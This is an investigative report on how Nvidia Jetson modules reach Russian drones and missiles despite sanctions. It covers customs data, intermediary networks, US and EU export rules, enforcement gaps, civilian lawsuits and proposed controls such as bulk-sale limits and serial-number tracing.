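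Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The Guardian reported that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

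Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). But the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

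Russia can use the consensus rule again when the group finishes its work. States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, but Russia would not have to join.

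## How the modules reach Russia

Nobody has published the full route of any Jetson from Nvidia to a Russian weapon. Customs data show that intermediaries have sent Nvidia products worth more than €100 million to Russia since the full-scale invasion, but the published figures do not separate Jetsons from other products. The parts found in the weapons suggest that Russian drone makers buy parts in China, and the date on one module shows that it reached Russia at least three years after the main sanctions began.

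### What Yle found in the customs data

At least 300 companies sent about $108 million worth of Nvidia products to Russia despite sanctions, most of them only once, Morales reported in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (2026) on 6 December. The finding comes from the investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which other outlets had covered a day earlier. Those outlets give the total as "more than €100 million", so the dollar figure was probably converted from a rounded minimum and is less exact than it looks.

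The title of Morales's article also narrows the finding to GPUs, the processors in graphics cards and AI servers, whereas the other outlets describe the goods more loosely as products, components or microchips. A Jetson contains a GPU, so either description could include it.

Yle's journalists used customs statistics from February 2022 onward. The great majority of the goods were already on EU or US sanctions lists when they left for Russia, according to LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026). China had the most suppliers, and others were in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. The United States or the EU later imposed sanctions on nearly 80 suppliers, about a quarter of the total, as UNN reported in *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components*. Some of the Russian buyers were also under sanctions,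 and some work directly for the arms industry, according to *Чипы Nvidia оказались в российских ракетах и дронах* (2026), from the Ukrainian financial site Minfin.

None of these outlets breaks the total down by product or year, or explains where Yle got the data. For an earlier study of Finnish trade with Russia, *MOT selvitti*, Yle's investigative programme MOT bought customs statistics from a commercial database. MOT warned that the data covered only some of the Finnish companies involved and had gaps after autumn 2022. If the journalists used a similar source this time, the true total is higher.

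Two of the intermediaries were Finnish. Luminor, from Vantaa, sent Nvidia microchips from Finland at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that Luminor's chief executive, Gabriel Temin, is charged with violating sanctions and denies the charges. In 2023 Головне в Україні reported that the US Treasury had put Luminor and a sister company on its sanctions list for supplying Russia with foreign electronics. According to Finnish authorities, the suspected offences began on 18 March 2022, less than a month after the invasion.

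The other company, Finnlife, was the agent for a different shipment to Mayak. An agent usually handles the customs papers and arranges transport. The cargo, listed in the customs data as Nvidia computer equipment, travelled from Turkey to Russia. Finnlife had worked closely with Luminor, and Mayak was already a customer, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026). Finnlife's owner denies breaking sanctions and says that EU customs authorities cleared all the company's freight and that the goods were not on the sanctions lists.

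The Finnlife case shows that a company can appear in a customs record without having sold the goods or had them in its own country. The descriptions of the two shipments, "microchips" and "computer equipment", are also too vague to identify the product, and could refer to graphics cards just as easily as to Jetsons.

### Why the total is not a count of Jetsons

At $249 each, the price of the cheapest Jetson, $108 million would have bought about 434,000 modules. This is an upper limit and almost certainly far too high. The missile's module resembled an Orin NX, which costs more. Tom's Hardware found one in a German shop for €685, or about €576 without tax, and at the pre-tax price €100 million would buy about 174,000. Smugglers' fees would reduce the number further.

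The same money could also have been spent on servers instead of Jetsons. Bloomberg found that an Indian company, Shreya Life Sciences, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. *Russia finds way to buy sanctioned Nvidia AI chips* (Kryzhnyi, 2024) puts their value at about $300 million, or roughly $270,000 each. At that price, 400 servers would account for the full amount Yle found.

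At the top of Beskrestnov's estimate, the V2U alone would use about 18,000 modules a year. They would cost about $4.5 million at the lowest price and a little over €10 million at the German price, which is somewhere between 4% and 10% of Yle's total. That total is therefore large enough to include a steady trade in Jetsons, although the customs data do not show that one exists.

The total may also leave out a lot of Nvidia technology. Shreya's servers were worth nearly three times as much as all the goods Yle counted over more than four years. The likely explanation is that exporters declare a server under its manufacturer's name, in this case Dell. Bloomberg's finding also leaves it uncertain whether the servers contained Nvidia processors. Kryzhnyi says they did, but they could have had AMD ones instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to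 Russia*.

WireScreen, a research company that analyses Chinese business records, had the same problem when it studied a Chinese reseller called Runli. Trade records showed that Runli had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies, but did not identify who made the processors, TechRadar reported in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

A drone maker can also buy a Jetson already built into another company's computer, and the exporter might then declare the computer under that company's name. If Yle's journalists searched the customs data for "Nvidia", they would have missed that shipment. Yle's €100 million total could therefore be far more than Russia spent on Jetsons and still not include all of them.

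No published evidence links any of these shipments to a weapon, either. The full title of Morales's article describes the goods as "chips later found in AI drones and cruise missiles", but nobody has shown that any of the modules HUR found came from the sales Yle found.

### Why most of the companies appear only once

The three hundred companies, most of which made one shipment each, may be separate opportunists or a much smaller number of groups that keep changing names. Investigations of the trade in other American chips suggest that such groups run at least some of that trade.

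The Wire China (2023) linked Winninc and AOOK, two chip sellers under US sanctions, to at least four other companies that were not sanctioned. Its reporters found the links through ownership data, website registrations, Hong Kong company records and addresses. Many of the unsanctioned companies were still shipping chips to Russia. They had their own names and websites, so they would look like unrelated sellers in a customs database.

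The New York Times did a much larger study, covering nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods between 2022 and 2024. More than 6,000 companies had sent Russia goods worth almost $4 billion. Three of them, Saril Overseas, Kvantek and Superchip, shared an address near Hong Kong's financial district and had sent about $15 million worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*. (The full title puts the whole $4 billion through that address, but by the article's own figures the three companies handled less than half of one per cent.)

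The Russian buyers' names also changed. The Hong Kong companies' customers included Staut, which supplies electronics to the Russian military. Within a few months of the US Treasury sanctioning Staut in July 2023, the sellers had moved most of their shipments to two other Russian companies. Alexey Chichenev, who controlled Saril Overseas on paper, claimed not to know who was behind the company. He already lived in Hong Kong and said a friend of a friend in Moscow had asked him for help.

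This evidence concerns chips in general, and the article does not mention Nvidia among the makers. Without ownership data, it is impossible to tell how many separate groups Yle's 300 companies belong to. But one would expect the pattern Yle found if smugglers used a new company for each delivery. That practice would also give an honest supplier little reason for suspicion, because a new company has no record of shipments to Russia.

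### China, Hong Kong and other transit points

Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. According to The Insider, US officials have told Reuters that China and Hong Kong remain major transit points for restricted technology going to Russia. Both claims are consistent with Yle's data, in which China had the most suppliers of Nvidia products.

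The 60% figure covers all foreign components, and many of those in Russian drones are Chinese products that a Chinese company can simply sell to Russia. The share of American parts that come through China could be higher or lower. Ukraine has not published a separate figure for Jetsons.

American chips were already reaching Russia by this route through Hong Kong and China early in the war. By April 2023, Japan's Nikkei Asia had found that these shipments had grown more than tenfold in a year, to $740 million, according to Re: Russia's *The One-Sided Fence* (2023). Sellers in Hong Kong and China had evidently taken over much of the trade within about a year of the invasion.

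Some of them now advertise openly. Runli, a company from the Chinese city of Foshan, has a Russian-language channel on the messaging service Telegram. On 12 October 2026 it offered 80 servers with eight Nvidia B300 processors each, which it said were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. Such servers sold for around $1 million each on China's grey market in April, so the offer would have been worth about $80 million, not far short of the total Yle found.

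Runli offered restricted Nvidia chips, but WireScreen could not confirm that it had ever shipped any. Its customers did include at least one military supplier, PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics company that says it supplies equipment for Russian state defence orders. The EU sanctioned PSK Patriot in October. In July Runli had also advertised rugged laptops with powerful graphics processors for "military and special projects". None of the advertisements that TechRadar describes was for a Jetson.

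Gamers Nexus, the American hardware channel, also investigated shipments of Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre processors to Russia. According to RBC-Ukraine, it found that the processors had gone through China with the help of shell companies. This trade is separate from the one in Jetsons. The same smugglers may deal in both, but no published report shows that they do.

Turkey is another important route. The German economic research institute ifo found that more than a third of the EU's military goods that reach Russia go through Turkey, and 23% through China, according to Adevărul's *Rusia a cumpărat produse Nvidia de peste 100 de milioane de euro*. These figures are compatible with the Ukrainian estimate because ifo looked only at goods from the EU, and they suggest that the route depends partly on where the goods start. A Jetson that a distributor first sold in Germany may be more likely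 to pass through Turkey, like the cargo that Finnlife handled, than one first sold in Shenzhen.

China's foreign ministry denies sending weapons or military equipment to either side in the war. The denial could be true even if most of Russia's Jetsons come through China, because a Jetson is an ordinary commercial product until someone puts it in a weapon.

### The carrier board and the manufacturing date

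The parts recovered from the weapons support the Chinese route independently of the customs data. The Jetson in the V2U was on a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop, and most of the drone's other parts were also Chinese. The simplest explanation is that the drone's maker bought the board and module together as a finished computer, from Leetop or one of its dealers. Most Orin NX products in shops are small finished computers or developer kits, and bare modules are harder to find, according to Tom's Hardware.

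But Russia could have bought the module elsewhere and fitted it to the board itself, since the two plug together. A Leetop board is also weak evidence that Leetop knew where the computer was going, since the company may have sold it to a Chinese dealer without being told. And even if the last sale took place in China, the module's first buyer could have been in another country.

Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that the boards with Nvidia chips from the Zaporizhzhia drones were stamped "Made in China". This is a much weaker clue, because Chinese factories make electronics for the whole world and a board sold in any country could have the same stamp. Mint adds that it is still unclear how the Russian military got the computers.

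The Shahed MS001 contained a developer kit instead, which the buyer could have got without a business account or a Chinese supplier. Russia's weapons makers may therefore have more than one source of Jetsons, or they may have a single dealer who sells them whatever they ask for.

The date on the S-71M's module, March 2025, is the best evidence of when the trade took place. The main Western sanctions were three years old by then, so someone sent the module to Russia while they were in force, even if it was second-hand.

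The date also limits how many records anyone would have to search, because all the sales of this module, from Nvidia's own to the last one in Russia, took place within 17 months. Companies normally keep invoices for longer than that. A single module cannot show how large the trade was in 2025, but it shows that the trade continued after the period covered by the New York Times' study of shipments.

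### What Nvidia can know about a buyer

Nvidia knows more about its direct customers than their billing addresses. In November 2025 it began to report revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. The change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings it attributed to Chinese customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Nvidia could evidently identify which companies outside China had Chinese owners or head offices when it had a reason to.

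It also cautions that a customer's headquarters, the final user and the shipping destination may all be in different places. This applies strongly to the Jetson. When Nvidia sells a batch to a distributor, it doesn't see which schools, start-ups or smugglers buy from that distributor.

Unlike anyone else in the chain, Nvidia can compare orders from all its distributors. If one of them suddenly doubled its orders for a single model, Nvidia could ask why. It would likely notice Russia's purchases of 18,000 modules a year if they all went through one small distributor, but it could easily overlook them if they were spread among hundreds of thousands of sales around the world.

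It is unclear how carefully Nvidia checks even its direct partners. RiCloud AI, a Californian cloud company that IBTimes UK links to a Chinese parent, became an official Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was founded, when it would have had little history to examine. Nvidia did not publicly explain what checks it had made. There is no finding of wrongdoing by RiCloud, and a cloud company is a very different customer from a Jetson distributor.

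Huang's testimony to Congress does not show how much the company knows. UNN reports that when members asked him about AI chips and China, he answered 138 times that he did not remember and 122 times that he did not know. The questions were not about the Jetson, and a chief executive may well not know what the export compliance staff know.

### What distributors and resellers can know

Distributors and companies like Leetop can better judge the next buyer. They have the buyer's name, delivery address, payment and order size, and they can look up what the buyer's company does.

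A Finnish case shows how much such a check might reveal. Finnish customs suspect a company in North Karelia, near the Russian border, of illegally exporting €2.7 million worth of electronics to Russia in 2022 and 2023. The company had previously worked in "wooden art and tourism" and had never exported anything before, according to WorldECR's *Finland investigates €2.7 million electronics export scheme to Russia* (2025). Ukrinform's *Finland probing company suspected of selling sanctioned goods to Russia* reports that it bought semiconductors, processors and connectors in the United States, Europe and China, then sold them to companies in the EU and Hong Kong and sent some directly to Russia.

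The reports do not mention Nvidia products, and the company may have given its suppliers a convincing explanation. But any supplier that looked up the company would have had good reason to ask why a woodcraft business needed so many processors. A more careful smuggler would set up a company that claims to make robots, and a supplier that looked it up would find nothing odd.

Some sellers turn suspicious buyers away. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Gamers Nexus investigation, Chinese intermediaries ran short of H100 and H200 processors around the time of Huang's resignation and urgently tried to order from an independent American IT company. The company refused because it feared prosecution. It had more reason to be careful than most Jetson sellers, since these processors cost many times as much and are far better known as a target for smugglers.

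Fear of prosecution can also discourage a seller from questioning a good customer, if the seller can be punished only for what it knew. After the shipments from India came to light, the news site GZERO Media noted that it was unclear what the United States could do about them unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen.

Sellers later in the chain know less about where a module started, but it is more obvious to them where it is going. The last exporter has to put a Russian address on the customs form. Luminor must have known that Mayak was in St Petersburg, and Runli writes its advertisements in Russian. These sellers may argue, as Finnlife's owner does, that the goods were not on a sanctions list, but they can't claim they didn't know the goods would end up in Russia. They are also the least likely to stop, because they have chosen to make selling to Russia their business.

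Private sellers of used modules know the least about their buyers. A student who sells a Jetson online after finishing a project sees a username and a delivery address, perhaps in the same city. Nobody could reasonably expect the student to suspect that the module is going to a missile factory. But if a customer wants several hundred of the same module, a dealer in used electronics would have good reason to ask what they are for, because few schools or hobbyists need that many.

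## What export law requires and who enforces it

US law forbids sending a Jetson Orin to a Russian weapons maker without a licence, and US policy is to refuse such licences. Selling the same module to a shop in Shenzhen or Istanbul is normally lawful. In cases between these two, a seller's duties depend largely on what it knows about the buyer, and the rules define "knowledge" more broadly than most people would.

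### Whether export controls cover the Jetson

In its report on the Zaporizhzhia attack, Tom's Hardware wrote that US export controls cover data-centre AI chips but not modules like the Jetson Orin. This is true only of the controls on advanced AI chips. The United States introduced these controls in October 2022 because it feared that China would use such chips to overtake it militarily, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

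The controls on Russia are separate and much broader. The US Commerce Department sorts sensitive products by Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Nvidia lists all Jetson modules and developer kits under 5A992.c in its *Jetson FAQ*, and Arrow, a large distributor, lists the Orin NX under the same number in *900-13767-0010-001*. That number covers mass-market products that contain encryption. Products under 5A992.z count as "Artificial Intelligence commodities" in the licensing rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, but the Jetson's 5A992.c classification puts it outside the AI controls.

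The letter hardly matters for Russia, because the regulation, eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, requires a licence to send any product with an export control classification number (ECCN) to Russia or to transfer it between parties there. Commerce reviews nearly all applications under a policy of denial and considers only a few kinds case by case, such as those for medical goods or flight safety.

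A narrow exclusion allows products under 5A992.c to go without a licence to certain civilian users in Russia, mainly allied embassies and the local offices of companies from the United States and allied countries. A Jetson can therefore be in Russia lawfully, for example at the Moscow branch of a European company. But the branch would need a licence to pass it on to a drone factory, which is not a permitted user.

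Nvidia's FAQ lists the origin of the Orin NX and Orin Nano as "China or USA". US law covers an American-made module wherever it is. It can also cover a Chinese-made one, through rules that extend US controls to certain foreign goods made with US technology. These rules do not apply to exports from allied countries with similar controls, so a Chinese-made module sent from Germany to Russia would mainly fall under German and EU law.

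The regulation applies to both new and used goods, so a reseller needs a licence to send a second-hand Jetson to Russia, just as Nvidia would. Nvidia's point about used modules may explain how Russia gets them, but exporting them there without a licence is still illegal.

The FAQ also lists the places where Nvidia offers each module. Russia is not among them, which supports the company's claim that it does not sell the Jetson there. The list for the Orin NX includes China, Hong Kong, Serbia and Turkey, all of which have been transit points for goods bound for Russia. Parts of the FAQ date from 2023, so Nvidia may have changed the list since.

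### The list of high-priority goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has worked with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom to identify 50 kinds of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. The bureau's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) lists them by tariff code, the number customs offices use to classify goods.

The Orin NX is on the list, at least under the code Arrow uses, 8471.50, which covers computer processing units. The list puts that code in Tier 3.A, among electronic components that have many possible suppliers. But Arrow classifies the Orin Nano (*900-13767-0030-000*) under 8473.30, which is not on the list. The two modules fit the same carrier board and differ mainly in speed. A customs officer who searches for the listed codes could find the Orin NX and miss the Orin Nano.

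Every product on the list needs a licence for export to Russia (Thompson Hine, *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items*, 2023). The Orin Nano needs one too, because of its export control classification number (ECCN). For US purposes, the list is therefore mainly a warning to sellers, banks and freight companies about which goods Russia is looking for.

The bureau gives the most attention to nine codes in the first two tiers. It has published advice on what exporters of those goods should ask their customers and a sample form for customers to sign, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. A loose processor falls in Tier 1, but a complete Jetson module does not under either of Arrow's codes. The advice therefore doesn't apply to the module, although a drone maker can use a module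 more easily than a loose processor.

In its *Export Regulations*, Nvidia publishes the codes for its products "as is" and tells users that they are responsible for obeying the law. This protects Nvidia if a customer relies on a wrong code, but does not remove Nvidia's duties as a seller.

### What a seller has to check

The party that sends a module to Russia needs the licence. This is usually the last foreign reseller, which can break US law even if it has never had a presence in the United States.

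Nvidia and its distributors sell to countries where a Jetson normally needs no licence, but the law forbids them to make a sale if they know the buyer will send the goods to Russia illegally. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules by selling to a middleman.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability". The authorities can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A distributor that suspects a customer of supplying Russia therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

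The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* describes what sellers should do. A seller should first look for "red flags", which are unusual circumstances that suggest the goods may be going to a forbidden user or country. If there are none, the seller can generally believe what the customer says and has "no affirmative duty" to investigate further. If there are any, the seller must ask about the final user, the use and the destination. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. Otherwise, the seller should stop or take the matter to the bureau, because a seller that continues risks having "knowledge" of a violation.

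Several of the published red flags fit the trade in Jetsons:

- The customer will not say what the product is for.
- The product does not suit the customer's business. The bureau's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.
- The customer has little or no business history.
- The final destination is a freight company.
- The goods are to take an odd route.

The Finnish woodcraft company that bought processors would have raised at least the second of these. A new company that claims to make robots might raise only the third, as many honest start-ups would.

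A company must also make sure its staff report what they notice, because the authorities can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. If a salesperson at a distributor learns that a customer's goods are going to St Petersburg and tells nobody, the distributor may still be liable.

### What Nvidia has to know

Nvidia knows that some of its modules end up in Russian weapons, but this is probably not enough to give it "knowledge" about any particular sale. If Nvidia sold 500,000 modules a year and Russia's drone makers used 18,000, the top of the estimate for the V2U, fewer than 4% would go to Russia. Nvidia would then have no reason to think it highly probable that a given order was headed there.

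The serial numbers that Vlasiuk sends to manufacturers could change this. If Nvidia traced several recovered modules to the same distributor, that distributor's next order would be much more suspicious. Nvidia would have to ask where the earlier modules had gone, and it would take a legal risk if it accepted a poor answer.

This also gives a manufacturer an incentive not to trace recovered modules, since it may have fewer legal duties if it never tries. Under the guidance, a company should not block information that reaches it in the normal course of business, which would arguably include a letter from a Ukrainian official listing serial numbers. But without a red flag, the company does not have to look for such information.

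Nvidia may therefore be complying with the law without doing what Vlasiuk asks. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether the company has ignored a red flag.

### The EU's contract clause

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022, the EU has banned companies from exporting them from Europe to Russia, even to civilian buyers (European Commission, 2023). Before that, the ban covered only military users.

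The EU also tries to control resale by buyers in other countries. Under Article 12g of its sanctions regulation, exporters of certain sensitive goods must forbid buyers by contract to re-export them to Russia or for use there. The requirement took effect on 20 March 2024 and covers goods on the EU's version of the high-priority list, according to the text published by Better Regulation. Sales to certain partner countries are exempt, and older contracts were exempt until 20 December 2024 at the latest.

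The contract must also contain adequate remedies, meaning real consequences if the buyer breaks its promise. The European Commission (2024) advises exporters not to sell to a buyer outside the EU that will not accept the clause. The National Law Review's *EUxterritoriality EU Sanctions No Russia Clause* prints the Commission's model wording, in which the buyer promises not to send the goods to Russia "directly or indirectly".

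Tariff codes matter more in EU law than in US law. If EU exporters use the same codes as Arrow, a German distributor would need to include the clause in its contract to sell an Orin NX to a Turkish company, but might not need it for an Orin Nano. The difference seems hard to justify, since Ukraine has found an Orin Nano developer kit in a Shahed drone.

The clause binds only the buyer who signs it. If that buyer sells to a second company and the second to a third, the German distributor has no contract with the company that finally ships to Russia. The distributor can still hold the first buyer to its promise, but a buyer with a valuable account to lose has more reason to be careful than a shell company set up for one delivery.

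The newer Article 12gb requires companies to exercise due diligence when they sell high-priority goods. It also gives national authorities another way to act against sanctions evasion through other countries, according to the European Commission (2025). The due-diligence requirement goes further than the American guidance, under which much of a seller's duty begins only when there is a red flag. Neither the clause nor the due-diligence duty applies to a Hong Kong dealer that buys its modules in Asia and has no connection with the EU.

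### Whether governments are to blame

Chip makers tend to see the flow of parts to Russia as a matter for governments, and they have a good argument. Nvidia can stop supplying a distributor, but it cannot search a warehouse in Hong Kong, demand another company's customs records or arrest a smuggler. The law also lets sellers trust their customers in ordinary cases, so governments have to find the customers who lie.

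US penalties for exports to Russia are small. The Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over such exports since January 2025, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). The average fine is less than $1 million, which might ruin a small exporter but would barely affect a large chip maker's finances. The total excludes any criminal cases and any penalties from other departments, so it only partly measures US enforcement.

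YAC News also reports that the Geran-4 shot down in August contained American chips dated March 2026. The chips were used in Ukraine about five months after they were made, despite four years of restrictions.

Fines have little effect on a Hong Kong reseller with no American office. The main tool against such companies is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign buyers that need a licence to receive US technology. Once a company is listed, an American supplier can no longer claim that it saw nothing unusual about the customer. Commerce appears to have added no companies to the list since October 2025.

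Commerce has also suspended a rule that extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The suspension also covers a red flag that would have required sellers to find out how much of a foreign customer listed companies own. The rule would have helped against some networks that keep opening new companies, but not against companies linked only by a shared address or manager.

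In July 2026 the EU put 51 more entities under tighter restrictions on dual-use goods, including some in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to the EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. The package also included 37 listings linked to long-range drones. Earlier that year, the EU used its "anti-circumvention" tool for the first time, according to EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*. The tool lets the EU restrict sales of selected goods to a whole country that serves as a route to Russia.

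American senators have sharply criticised Commerce, but mostly over China. In November, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the agency "fails to enforce its own controls". According to Yeni Şafak, she demanded action to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese-linked firms and objected to the suspension of the subsidiaries rule, which she said would last until 10 January 2027. She also asked whether enforcement had been compromised by the reported $1.2 billion stake in Nvidia at Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Lutnick's sons now run. Commerce did not immediately respond.

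Cantwell also cited reports that Commerce had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. If the reports are right, Nvidia may have influenced how the government enforced the law, which weakens the argument that governments alone are to blame. The reports concern data-centre chips, and there is no sign that Nvidia has intervened in a case about Jetsons.

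Warren was already criticising Nvidia's compliance with export controls before the August reports about the drones. In June she asked the company's general counsel and a board member whether the directors were supervising compliance properly. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) mentions criminal cases over $160 million worth of data-centre chips and $510 million worth of servers, all connected with China.

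The US government's China policy complicates such cases. A judge in Houston ordered prosecutors in a smuggling case to produce White House communications about President Trump's decision to let vetted Chinese customers buy advanced Nvidia chips, but withdrew the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). A defendant might use such records to argue that the government did not consider the chips too dangerous to sell. That argument would be much harder to make in a case about Russia, because US policy is to refuse nearly every licence for exports there.

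There is no public record of a penalty or prosecution against Nvidia over chips in Russian weapons. The Finnish case against Luminor's chief executive is related because Luminor sent Nvidia microchips to Russia, but that case is against an intermediary.

### Lawsuits by Ukrainian victims

On 10 December 2025, lawyers for Ukrainian civilians filed five suits in Dallas against the American companies Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and Mouser Electronics, a distributor. Nvidia is not a defendant. The suits allege that the companies sold parts to third parties that they "knew or should have known" were supplying Russia, Curriden (2025) reported. One of the suits is on behalf of victims of an attack on a large children's hospital.

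Under the plaintiffs' "should have known" theory, a seller could be liable because a careful company would have found out. That is a lower standard than the one in the export rules, which requires that the seller was aware of a high probability or deliberately avoided the facts.

The companies got the lawsuits moved to federal court in February (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). They then asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the cases. At the hearing in May, a lawyer for Texas Instruments argued that the plaintiffs had not linked the companies' products to the attacks or shown any misconduct, The Texas Lawbook reported.

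On 1 July, Fitzwater dismissed the claims that the companies had sold their products negligently, but let the plaintiffs amend them (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*). The plaintiffs did so, and by late August the companies had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says*). There is no public sign of a ruling yet.

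RBC-Ukraine reported both sides' arguments. The companies express sympathy for the victims but say that American manufacturers are not liable for foreign military attacks they had no part in. They also say that private citizens cannot use Texas law to enforce federal export controls, that Russia bought many of the parts lawfully before 2022, and that some claims were filed too late. The plaintiffs reply that ordinary negligence law covers foreseeable harm, whether from a dog bite or from a company that ignores warning signs about who is buying its opioids. They say they learned where the chips came from only in September 2024 because the companies had concealed it.

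Some of these defences would be weaker for Nvidia. It could not argue that Russia bought the S-71M's module before the sanctions, because the module dates from 2025. Nvidia has also confirmed that its modules were in two Molniyas of the type that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. But the victims' families would have to show that the drone that hit the building contained an Nvidia module, and the published evidence for that is incomplete. They would also have to show that better checks by Nvidia would have kept the module out of Russia, which is difficult when nobody knows who sold it.

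A suit in New York tests a similar theory against Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment. Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families allege that its long-range wireless bridges were an important part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. The case concerns communications equipment, not chips inside the weapons. The law firm Littler expects it could lead to more suits against technology companies over the war, according to its article *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*.

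## Whether tighter controls would keep the modules out

No control would keep every Jetson out of Russia, because a courier could carry dozens in a suitcase. But a control could make the modules scarcer, more expensive or slower to arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) applies a similar standard to data-centre chips: a check that smugglers can evade is still useful if evading it costs them enough. The paper covers chips that cost far more than a Jetson and stay in one building, so some of its proposals suit a $249 module much better than others.

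### Stricter checks on buyers

US guidance already tells sellers to ask questions when something looks odd. A stricter rule would make them investigate certain buyers even when nothing looks odd. Avellar and Grunewald describe software that searches company filings and other public records for a customer's hidden owners. A seller can also compare the customer's stated use for the product with its actual business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the search as moderately effective and the comparison as weak.

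Both checks happen before the sale, so they cannot show where a module goes afterwards. The search for owners can also find a link only if it appears in some record. Alexey Chichenev controlled a Hong Kong chip exporter on paper as a favour to a friend of a friend, and software would struggle to find that kind of connection.

Distributors would have to pay for the software and for staff to read the results. Honest start-ups with little business history would wait longer for their orders. Someone would also have to verify that distributors did the checks. The US export control agency is short of money, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. They suggest private auditors with government accreditation, but no such system exists yet.

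### Limits on bulk sales

Sellers could spare students most of this trouble by checking only large orders. Anyone could buy a few modules, but a buyer who wanted more would have to show what they were for, perhaps with a product design and a factory address.

If unchecked buyers were limited to 20 modules a month each, Russia would need 75 of them to supply the V2U alone, which takes 1,500 modules a month at the top of Beskrestnov's estimate. If the limit were 100, it would need 15. Smugglers could probably manage either, since Yle found at least 300 companies sending Nvidia products to Russia. Still, each extra buyer would want a share of the money and might make a mistake or talk to the police.

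The limit also requires someone to add up each buyer's purchases from different shops, or one buyer could take 20 modules from each of ten distributors. Nvidia could collect the figures from its distributors, but it would miss sales of used modules and sales between small resellers. A company like Leetop, which builds Jetsons into finished computers, would pass any check as a bulk buyer, so the limit would have to apply to its customers too.

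An established robot maker could prove once that its business is legitimate and then order freely. This would be harder for a young company that has built five prototypes and now wants 500 modules for its first production run.

### Tracing recovered modules

Checks and limits apply to every large buyer, whether or not anyone suspects them of smuggling. Tracing a recovered module's serial number, as Vlasiuk asks manufacturers to do, can let investigators focus on the few sellers who handled it, but only if each seller records who bought which module.

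Avellar and Grunewald propose a central government register of data-centre chips and their owners. Officials would pick chips from it at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Calling in a Jetson this way would rarely make sense, because the paperwork could cost more than the module. But a similar register of Jetsons would make it much quicker to trace a module from a crashed drone.

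They also warn that nobody could follow every chip through every sale, since small resellers are scattered around the world and documents can be false. But Ukraine doesn't need to follow every module to find suspicious distributors. If 20 distributors of equal size supplied Russia by chance, each would account for two or three of 50 recovered modules on average. A distributor that accounted for 20 would warrant investigation.

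Markings can mislead investigators because they can be faked or misread. US prosecutors allege that men connected with the server maker Super Micro put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors, according to Avellar and Grunewald. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* dates the processor in the S-71M to October 2025, while HUR's database and Tom's Hardware give March. March has better support, and an investigator who relied on the wrong date would search seven months too late.

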